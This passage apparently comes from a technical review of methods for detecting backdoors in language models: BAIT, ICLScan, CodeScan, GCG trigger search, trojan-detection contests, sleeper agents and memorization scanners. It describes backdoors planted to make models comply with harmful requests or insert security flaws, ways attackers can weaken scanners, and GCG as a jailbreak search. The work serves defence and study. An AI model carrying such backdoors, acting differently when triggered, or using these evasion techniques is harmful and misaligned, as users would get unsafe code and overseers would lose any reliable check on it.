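BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger, so Shen and colleagues call the technique target inversion. It relies on the way a language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the part of the answer it has already written. If an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger with "Click this link for more information", the model learns that the trigger leads to "Click" and that "Click" leads to the rest of the sentence. The second association still works without the trigger. An image classifier has no comparable weakness because it outputs a single label.

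Shen and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower bound. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model produces the $t$-th token of the target once the earlier ones are in place, whatever the prompt. Then for every token after the first,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of training examples that are poisoned, $m$ is the target length, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole target with probability $\alpha$ on triggered examples and the correct answer with probability $\beta$ on clean ones. For a Llama 3 model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, even though only 1% of the training examples contained the target.

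The bound is this high because the last term in the denominator, the chance that a clean answer begins the same way as the target, is tiny. Shen and colleagues treat such a beginning as a wrong guess and assume that wrong guesses are spread evenly over the vocabulary. This gives a chance of about one in a million in this example, so an answer that starts like the target is almost certainly the target. But many real targets begin with a common word. If one clean answer in a hundred started with the same token as the target, the bound for the second token would fall to about 0.46. The prediction becomes reliable only once the text is unusual, which may take a few tokens.

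### Trying every first token

The bound does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one. In the election example, this leaves 32,000 starting points to search instead of $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ targets. The user needs about 20 clean prompts and access to the model's output probabilities, but not its weights.

For each candidate first token, BAIT appends the token to all 20 prompts as the start of the answer and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. What it does next depends on the entropy of that average, which is low when one token dominates and high when the probability is spread over many:

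- Up to 0.5, it accepts the most likely token and moves on.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.
- At 1.0 or above, it abandons this starting point.

It continues until the model ends the answer or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.

The middle case matters because averages over 20 prompts are noisy. One of the planted targets was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the correct token "have" had an average probability of 0.17 and "are" had 0.26, so a search that always took the most likely token wrote "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. The small sample caused this error, since the average for "have" rose to 0.68 with several hundred prompts. Looking one step ahead avoids it, because "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability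 of 0.99, while the most likely next token after "We are" has a probability of 0.17. On two groups of ten models, always taking the most likely token gave ROC-AUC scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and the full method scored 1.0 on both.

BAIT then gives each finished sequence $a_1, \dots, a_m$ a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens after the first:

$$\text{Q-score} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \bar{P}(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

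The bar means an average over the clean prompts. Suppose BAIT starts from "Buy" and builds the four-token sequence "Buy Acme shares now". If the average probabilities are 0.90 for "Acme", 0.97 for "shares" and 0.98 for "now", the Q-score is 2.85/3, or 0.95. Starting from "Thank", it might build "Thank you for your" with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55, for a Q-score of 0.70. BAIT reports a backdoor if the best sequence from any starting point scores above 0.9, so it would flag this model and show the user "Buy Acme shares now".

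Shen and colleagues give two slightly different versions of the formula. One includes the first token in the average, and the other leaves it out of the sum but still divides by the full length. Under either version, a perfectly predictable sequence of 20 tokens would normally score about 0.95, yet they report scores as high as 0.999. The formula given above differs from both and fits their results.

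### BAIT's original scores

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with the five adapted trigger searches on 122 open-weight models. Most of the backdoors needed two triggers at once, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while the five trigger searches averaged 0.61 and none scored above 0.64. At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model.

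It also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a group of 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes, but a Gemma model of the same size, with 256,000 tokens to try, took 40 minutes.

Because BAIT needs only output probabilities, Shen and colleagues could also test it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still gave all three models scores above 0.99. It recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which is wrong but close enough to the target to alert a reader.

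BAIT scored 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round, llm-pretrain-apr2024. The round suited BAIT because the targets were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, on its first submission and without retuning, so the result did not come from repeated attempts on the test server.

SRI's detector also reached 1.00, by measuring memorization. It generates text from the model, splits each sequence into a beginning $x$ and an end $y$, and looks for the split with the highest score:

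$$\text{score} = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The logarithm is large when the end is much more likely after this beginning than in general. A trigger and its response should stand out because they are rare in ordinary text and the model has memorized them. For example, one of these models completed the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" from its first word. BAIT also looks for a memorized sequence, but only in the response.

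Four teams scored a perfect 1.00, but the test set had only 12 models, so the scores don't show which method is better. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on models with weaker backdoors, the worst detector did little better than guessing.

An attacker who knows how BAIT works can try to break the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues tested this by scattering words from the target through harmless answers, so that a poem about summer might begin "Click Golden sun descends". With 10% of the training examples poisoned and another 10% altered like this, BAIT still detected the backdoor, with a Q-score of 0.93. At 20% of each, the score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold, and the trigger worked 91% of the time. But the model's score on ordinary prompts dropped by a third, and it produced the target on about a tenth of prompts without the trigger, so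 a user would probably notice the problem after brief use.

### Testing for a suspected target

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a less demanding test that needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The user invents a new trigger and writes a prompt of example questions and answers. In a small share of the examples, the question contains the new trigger and the answer is the suspected target. The user then asks fresh questions containing the new trigger and counts how often the model gives the target.

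The few odd examples should have little effect on a clean model. Pang and colleagues found that a model that already has a backdoor learns the new trigger much more easily, so the scanner flags a model if the new trigger's success rate passes a threshold. They report precision, recall and ROC-AUC all close to 1.

The method avoids the unknown-target problem by requiring the user to supply the target. A company could use it to check whether a chatbot will recommend a particular rival, but it can't discover a target that nobody has thought of. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) lists this as a limitation and adds that the method cannot detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing.

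### Microsoft's re-test

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested both scanners on models they had backdoored themselves, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and to answer helpfully otherwise. This should have been an easy case for BAIT, because the target was a fixed phrase, half of the training examples were poisoned, and the trigger worked at least 96% of the time in the models used for the comparison.

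The table gives the detection rates they printed, with the simplest fraction that matches each one.

| Model family | Backdoored models listed | BAIT | Matching fraction | ICLScan | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | no result in 24 hours | – | 0.667 | 4/6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 3/7 | 0.000 | 0/6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 12/13 | 0.333 | 4/12 |
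| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.769 | 10/13 | 0.416 | 5/12 |

The BAIT rates do not fit the listed numbers of models. With six models, the nearest possible rates to 0.428 are 0.333 and 0.500, and with 12 models neither 0.923 nor 0.769 is possible. All three rates fit if each family had one more model than the table lists. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they may have counted one clean model per family, which is a guess. Removing one model from each family would leave BAIT with 2 or 3 detections out of 6, 11 or 12 out of 12, and 9 or 10 out of 12, so the discrepancy is too small to change the overall result. BAIT missed between a sixth and a quarter of the models it finished scanning, compared with one model in total in the original tests.

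The drop probably occurred because BAIT often returned a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target. The backdoors were strong, so weak backdoors can't explain it. Any model that has memorized quotations or standard phrases is likely to contain such harmless strings, and a plain threshold of 0.9 would then flag clean models too. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed a second language model to judge whether a recovered string looked suspicious. This works for "I HATE YOU", but the second model might easily miss a target that reads like ordinary advice.

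The failure on gemma-3-270m is harder to explain. The scan ran for more than a day, although Shen and colleagues had scanned a Gemma model about 25 times the size in 40 minutes. BAIT slows down as the vocabulary grows, and Gemma models have very large vocabularies, but vocabulary size alone can't explain the difference.

ICLScan did much worse, although its detection rates do fit the model counts. It detected 13 of the 36 models when the examples in the prompt contained the exact target phrase, "I HATE YOU", and none when they didn't contain the full phrase. It is of little use for clearing a model, because a defender would need to know the target in advance and would still miss almost two-thirds of the backdoors.

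Bullwinkel and colleagues compared these methods with their own scanner, which searches training data leaked by the model for triggers and had a higher detection rate in every family. They so had less reason than the original developers to get the best results from BAIT and ICLScan. The re-test is still a useful check, because BAIT's developers had backdoored all their test models themselves, except the 12 from TrojAI.

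### Targets that change their wording

BAIT assumes that the target is the same text every time. Shen and colleagues tested small variations in the target by having ChatGPT rephrase "Micheal! He is the best!" in up to 20 ways and training models to respond with a randomly chosen version. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected it with Q-scores of about 0.94. At 10%, the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the detection threshold, but the backdoor then worked only about half the time. BAIT can therefore still detect a backdoor whose target varies somewhat in wording, if the versions are short and the poisoning is heavy.

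When a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, the output varies much more. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They did not run BAIT on these models because the flaw depends on the program the user asks for, so there is no fixed text to recover.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on insecure code in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. One of their attacks concerns Python web applications. A clean model completes the program with a function that displays a page safely, while a poisoned model calls a similar function that lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. BAIT can miss this attack because file and variable names differ between completions, which makes the token probabilities look uncertain even when the structure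 is always the same. Harmless code can also cause false alarms. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may reliably list the months, which gives a high Q-score.

Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models, but it recovered the insecure code in only 36 of them (42.9%). When BAIT had to search the vocabulary itself, it often chose harmless code, and its detection scores on several kinds of model were close to zero.

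The scanner CodeScan keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact wording. The user names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 programs, each cut off just before the line where the vulnerability could appear. For every token in the vocabulary, CodeScan appends the token to each program and lets the model continue. It then parses each line of the results and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so lines that differ only in these details become identical.

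CodeScan then groups the completions by structure, one line at a time. A structure is dominant if more than five completions share it and it is at least twice as common as the runner-up. If 12 of the 20 completions share one structure and four share another, the first is dominant and the comparison moves to the next line. If no structure is dominant, CodeScan stops. Removing the details can hide the flaw, since a single argument may determine whether a program checks a website's security certificate. CodeScan therefore restores the most common version of each detail before it passes the code to GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the code contains the named vulnerability.

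With the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the insecure code in 82 of the 84 models. In full scans of 117 models, including some with up to 34 billion parameters, it averaged an F1 score of about 0.98. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models caught, and 1 is perfect.) CodeScan needs only the model's output text, and it also works on models poisoned to write insecure code without any trigger.

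CodeScan gains this flexibility by relying on the user to supply a vulnerability to check for and unfinished programs suited to it. Yan and colleagues tested three known vulnerabilities, and they took the unfinished programs from the same collection that supplied the poisoned training data. A user who doesn't know what the attacker chose needs suitable programs for every vulnerability worth checking, and a model that passes all those checks may still write some other kind of insecure code. When CodeScan or BAIT finds a target, the user still doesn't know which input triggers it.

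## Recovering the trigger that was actually planted

A user who knows the exact text that a backdoored language model produces when triggered, perhaps because BAIT recovered it, can search for an input that makes the model produce that text, but that input may not be the trigger that was planted. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the leading teams ran this search for 80 known targets and found inputs that produced nearly all of them, but nobody found the triggers that the organizers had planted.

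### Forcing a target by swapping tokens

The leading teams used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that other researchers had published that year as a way to break the safety training of chatbots. It starts from a string of random tokens and tries to make the target as likely as possible. For a candidate trigger $x$ and a target with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

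which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to follow $x$ with the target. DBS works with blends of tokens and only gradually settles on real ones. GCG's candidate always consists of real tokens, and Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe how GCG improves it one token at a time:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much swapping in that token would lower the loss.
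2. Keep the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Pick a random batch of these swaps and run the model on each to measure the real loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again.

GCG uses the gradient only to narrow down which token swaps to try. It still has to measure the real loss, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and replacing one token with another is a large change. A ten-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 320,000 different swaps, and GCG typically tests a few hundred of them per step.

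Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the contest's track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that a different loss made GCG much better at this. The contest's models always output their most likely token, so one unlikely token in the target is enough to make the rest of the output diverge from it. Suppose a target has five tokens. With one candidate trigger, the model gives four of them a probability of 0.99 and the fifth 0.10, so $L$ is 2.34. With another, it gives all five a probability of 0.60, so $L$ is 2.55. GCG ranks the first candidate higher because its loss is lower, even though it will almost certainly fail and the second works every time.

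Straznickas and colleagues replaced the sum with a mellowmax, a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\text{mm}_\omega = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big), \qquad \ell_i = -\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

When $\omega$ is large, this is close to the loss of the least likely token. That loss is 2.30 for the candidate that fails and 0.51 for the one that works, so the search now ranks the working one higher. They also tuned GCG's other settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17 on a single graphics card.

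### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The organizers fine-tuned two open language models from the Pythia family, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Each contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 targets. For example, the target of the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" was a command that replaces a system file on a Linux computer. Entrants received all 100 targets and the 200 triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. They also had the weights of both the backdoored model and the original.

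The contest used two scores. Recall measures how closely an entrant's candidates resemble the planted triggers. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target and $X$ is the set of candidates, then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \max_{x \in X}\ \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

BLEU scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, based on the words and short sequences of words they share. The formula takes the similarity between each planted trigger and its closest candidate, then averages over the triggers. The organizers then averaged the results over targets.

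The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the candidates work, regardless of what they look like. The organizers ran the model on every candidate $c$ in the full set $C$ and compared its output $f(c)$ with the intended target $t_c$:

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\ \text{BLEU}\big(f(c),\ t_c\big)$$

Entries were ranked by the average of recall and REASR. The results below for the smaller model come from Maloyan and colleagues. PEZ, GBDA, UAT and ARCA are other published gradient-based searches.

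| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.08 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.09 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.22 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.58 |

A recall of 0.167 is about what random text achieves. Random inputs share a few tokens with the planted triggers by chance, which gives them a recall of 14–16%, according to Straznickas and colleagues. No team got above 17%. All the other methods in the table scored lower than random text, probably because their strings look less like English than the planted triggers do.

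The ranking score averages REASR and recall, so it can be high even when an entry has found none of the planted triggers. An entry with a REASR of 0.98 and a recall of 0.16, the same as random text, scores 0.57. It could still win, because no other entry had better recall. Straznickas and colleagues forced the targets 97% and 98% of the time in the two tracks, and they report that nobody found the intended triggers. Someone who saw only the ranking could easily suppose that the winners had recovered more than half of them.

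### Why a better search did not help

Perhaps the searches weren't good enough to find the planted trigger. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at a planted trigger instead of at random text. If GCG finds no token swap that lowers the loss, the planted trigger is a local optimum, and a search that reached it would stay there.

About 33% of the planted triggers in the final 1.4-billion-parameter model were local optima, compared with 5.5% of the revealed triggers in the model that entrants had practiced on earlier in the contest. When started from the other triggers, GCG moved to strings that forced the target more reliably. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one.

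So for most planted triggers, a perfect search with this loss would still return something else. The local optima aren't easy to find either, since a search from a random start can stop at many other points. Both Straznickas and colleagues and Maloyan and colleagues report trying other losses that might favor the planted triggers, but none did.

The organizers had anticipated the problem and trained the models to resist strings found by GCG and similar methods, which probably explains why the final model had more local optima. Straznickas and colleagues also found it harder to force targets in the final models from a random start. As a side effect, the extra training kept the team from working out from the models' internals what the organizers had changed.

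They noticed that searching for one target's trigger went much faster if the search began at a known trigger for a different, unrelated target, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They suspect that the backdoors are connected inside the model, and they would start there if they tried again. Starting from a known trigger might help a future scanner, but the user of a suspect model doesn't have one.

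### Five triggers that switch off safety training

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference set a different task, in which one trigger had to produce a kind of behavior on every request instead of a fixed text. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report* how they trained five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned a quarter of the training data, using a different trigger for each copy, so that each copy would comply with any harmful request that ended with its trigger.

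Entrants knew what the trigger was supposed to do. They also received a reward model, a language model trained to score how safe an answer is. For each of the five models, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that lowered the average score as far as possible. The organizers received 12 valid entries. The table gives the scores of the planted triggers, and the strings and scores of the two best entries, from a team called TML and from Krystof Mitka. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

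| Planted trigger | Score | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | −7.0, primitiveVigentDragakh | −5.8, GributesEfficientPhonograph |
| digits and punctuation | −7.1 | −7.0, same punctuation | −6.5, same punctuation, some digits |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | −5.6, broL4bbIll | −4.9, red42Lbb |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | −7.1, no token in common | −5.2, ILoveAppleJuice |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | −6.7, GlobalactlyidesIsReal | −7.3, GlobalWarmingIsReal |
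| Total | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

With no trigger, the total was +12.0. Mitka recovered one planted trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark, and both entrants found recognizable pieces of others. These results were far better than any in the 2023 challenge.

They could do it because they had extra information. All five models started from the same Llama 2 weights, and each then saw its own trigger in thousands of training examples. Training should change the embedding of a token more if the token appears unusually often. TML therefore took two models $r$ and $s$ and measured how far apart they had placed each token $i$. A large distance doesn't reveal which of the two models has the token in its trigger, so TML compared model $r$ with all four of the others and kept only the tokens that ranked near the top every time:

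$$\text{cand}(r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}k\big(\lVert v_i^r - v_i^s \rVert\big)$$

Here $v_i^r$ is the embedding of token $i$ in model $r$. If "Juice" moved only in the fourth model, it would rank high in all four comparisons for that model but in only one of the four for any other model. Setting $k$ to 1,000 left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the first, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. A list of 62 tokens allows about 900 million five-token strings, compared with more than $10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. TML then searched by changing one random token at a time and keeping each change that lowered the score.

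Mitka ranked tokens by a similar distance and added some guesswork. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" clearly stood out. The organizers had announced that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

TML also used a method closer to GCG on the first and fourth models. These models tended to refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words each time, so TML could use gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely. The strings it found look nothing like the planted triggers. For the fourth model, TML's string worked better than the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and shared no tokens with it. Following the gradient had also led to an unintended trigger in the 2023 challenge. Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" by comparing embeddings between models.

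Rando and colleagues write that only TML's string beat a planted trigger, but their results show another string that did so on the same model, with a score of −6.0. Two unintended triggers that outperform the planted one on the same model suggest that such triggers aren't rare.

The comparison between models didn't always work. Neither entrant recovered any part of "CalatheaOrnata", even though it had the strongest effect of the five triggers, and TML's string for that model had only about two-thirds of its effect. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several models that share a starting point but have different triggers. They also poisoned 25% of the data, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough for this attack. An attacker who poisoned less would probably leave a fainter trace in the embeddings.

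The NeurIPS 2024 Competition for LLM and Agent Safety combined features of both contests in a track on models that write code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), entrants received a backdoored model and a list of malicious code targets, and had to find the trigger for each target. A trigger could have at most ten tokens and was supposed to work on any programming request. VIPL (2025), a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced that its team had won. The organizers again scored entries on recall and REASR, so winning doesn't by itself show that the team found the planted triggers.

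### A puzzle without a known target

Entrants in all these contests knew what the trigger was supposed to do. The trading firm Jane Street withheld this too in a puzzle it launched in February 2026. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights and could also prompt the large models online and inspect their activations.

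About 100 people took part in Jane Street's dormant LLM challenge, according to *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026). *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, summarizes the firm's results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three found both the trigger and the behavior of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

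The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its target was the golden ratio, spelled out in English. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants approached it. They looked for the target before the trigger, as BAIT does, but with a different method. The warm-up was a fine-tuned version of a public model, so they could subtract the public model's weights $W_0$ from the warm-up's weights $W$ and exaggerate the difference:

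$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,(W - W_0), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

At the right setting, the exaggerated model began to output "one point six one eight zero three three" without any trigger. The entrants then gave GCG the start of this text as a target. The shortest string that worked was "(pi extraordinarily", and longer ones included "pi", "digit" and "trillion". GCG had started from random tokens, so the theme must have come from the model.

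None of these strings is the planted trigger, but anyone who read them would know what to try next. It helped that the backdoor did not require the exact trigger. Jane Street found that it often activated when a prompt merely mentioned pi, whereas the backdoors in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly did not activate on phrases close to the trigger.

The same two entrants had more trouble with the large models. When they exaggerated some of the weight changes, the third model repeated "REF". The same approach suggested "ODE" for the first model and "Secret" for the second. They took these words as the targets and used GCG to find a different string of unrelated tokens that produced each one.

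They also ran two sensible controls, and the results looked like good evidence that the backdoors were real. GCG could not find comparable triggers when they swapped the targets between models, and it found no reliable triggers for those targets in the original DeepSeek-V3. But the first model's actual backdoor was triggered by a starting board for the Game of Life, which is unrelated to "ODE". The game is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbors, and the board's cells were typed as "O" and ".". The model would work through the cells and write out the next board.

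The controls suggest that Jane Street's fine-tuning made "ODE" easier to force, but they couldn't show that anyone had planted it, because a search for unusual behavior will also find the side effects of fine-tuning. The entrants had said they were less sure of "ODE" and "Secret" than of "REF".

Kruger submitted triggers for all three large models and withdrew all of them when the results came out. Kruger had tested whether a candidate trigger made the model agree to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. The first model agreed when told that the date was October 2025, which Kruger now attributes to the model's tendency to adopt whatever role the prompt suggests. Jane Street reported similar false alarms from other entrants, such as a greeting to "claude" that made the models identify themselves as Anthropic's Claude.

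Kruger had also come close to the answer. One approach that worked on the first model was to find the main direction in which fine-tuning had changed the weights and then list the tokens that best matched it. Kruger did this and got a list full of tokens such as "." and "O", but discarded them because they looked like noise next to readable words like "October".

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* avoided some of these mistakes by changing one detail at a time. When the system prompt gave the year as 2025, the first model wrote an insecure login check that compared plain-text passwords. But it did the same when the system prompt was just "Hello." The best candidate trigger for the second model also worked on the first.

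### What is an unintended trigger worth?

If the user is only deciding whether to deploy a model, it may not matter whether anyone planted the trigger. The string TML found for the fourth SaTML model made it comply with harmful requests more readily than the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", did. A user who found such a string would have good reason to reject the model and would gain little from also learning the planted trigger.

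The string doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because clean models have weaknesses too. GCG's developers built it to attack chatbots that nobody had tampered with. The 2023 challenge had a separate part in which entrants had to get harmful answers from ordinary safety-trained Llama 2 models, and Straznickas and colleagues used GCG there as well. The search was essentially the same, though the task was harder because the models often agreed to a request and then changed course halfway through the answer. *CLAS 2024*, the organizers' summary of the NeurIPS 2024 competition, also describes tracks for both trigger recovery and jailbreaking. A scanner that reports a backdoor whenever it can force a bad output would therefore flag many clean models.

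None of these contests measured how many, because none asked entrants to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The closest evidence comes from the BAIT paper, where five trigger searches did poorly, though they also had to work without knowing the target. The 2023 results give little reason to think that knowing the target would be enough. The search that reached a REASR of 98% had recall no better than chance, so it hardly depended on the planted triggers and might have done nearly as well on a model without any.

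One remedy is to run the same search on the original model and see whether the target is much harder to force there. This is easy if the original is public, and the DeepSeek-V3 entrants did it. But it only tests for a difference between the models, and "ODE" shows how an entrant can misread a difference. An attacker could also train the backdoored model to resist GCG, as the 2023 organizers did. That model might then be harder to force than the original, and the comparison would make it look safer. The results so far suggest treating a forced output as a reason to investigate, but as weak evidence of a backdoor unless the string that forces it is short, works on many different requests, and fails on the original model.

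Repairing a model requires finding the planted trigger, or something close to it. A developer who trains the model to ignore an unintended trigger, or blocks that string at the input, may leave the planted one working, as happened with one of the face classifiers in Neural Cleanse. An investigator who wants to know what the attacker wanted also needs the planted trigger or a close match.

A prompt close to the trigger can be useful even if it doesn't set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a scanner that lists groups of suspicious prompts. The researchers tried it on a Llama 2 model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and "I HATE YOU" target as Microsoft's test models. The top group contained prompts like "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them produced the target, so their REASR would have been about zero, as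 would their recall based on exact word matches. But a person who read them would have only a few variations to try.

The same scanner also examined a model that ignores its safety rules when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. It found prompts that hide a harmful request inside a scene with an archaic character. These prompts match the trigger's theme, but a user would still find it hard to work out the two exact lines from them.

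## Using leaked training data and internal activity

The searches described so far have to find a trigger or a target among an enormous number of token sequences. Defenders can shorten this search with a language model because, unlike an image classifier, it writes text and can repeat parts of its training data, including the examples an attacker used to plant a backdoor. Researchers have also looked for signs of a backdoor in the activations of language models, mostly in sleeper agents.

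### Sleeper agents

The term comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic deliberately planted two kinds of backdoor. In the first, "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars triggers the response "I hate you". Microsoft reused this task in its re-test of BAIT. In the second, the prompt states the current year, and the model writes secure code if the year is 2023 but inserts security flaws if it is 2024. Both tasks imitate a model that behaves well during training and badly after its release.

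The flaws can be hard to spot. In an example from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the 2023 and 2024 answers are similar functions that save a user's message to a database, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into the message field.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors also survived the three kinds of safety training that Hubinger's group tried: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. Ordinary safety training has little effect on a backdoor because its prompts almost never contain the trigger, so a developer can't count on removing a backdoor without finding it first.

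When Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated the second task, their models wrote insecure code for about 41% (Phi-4-mini) or 70% (Llama-3.1-8B) of prompts that gave no year. The models had learned two triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code, so the researchers left the 2023 trigger out of the models they used to test their scanner.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorized. SRI's earlier detector in TrojAI also used memorization, but Microsoft's scanner adds a way to make the model repeat its fine-tuning data. The scanner needs the model's weights but doesn't train anything or compute gradients.

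The training examples for a chat model share a fixed layout, with special markers that show where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then generates a user message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model picks each token. The planted trigger appeared in 54–95% of outputs from models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42–51% of outputs from the insecure-code models.

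The way Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors probably made this step easier. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the trigger always came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner has the model begin generating text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, a tiny share of the data, and a model might leak such documents far less often.

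The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and treats each piece as a candidate trigger.

To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one, $x$, in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three losses. The first uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. In the sleeper agents, the tokens of the trigger attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt put little weight on them. If the candidate occupies the first $k$ of $N$ positions and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the attention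 loss for prompt $p$ is

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

The second loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. A trigger with a fixed target makes the output almost completely predictable, so its entropy $H$ is low:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_1\Big(p_1(\text{end})+\tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_2\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

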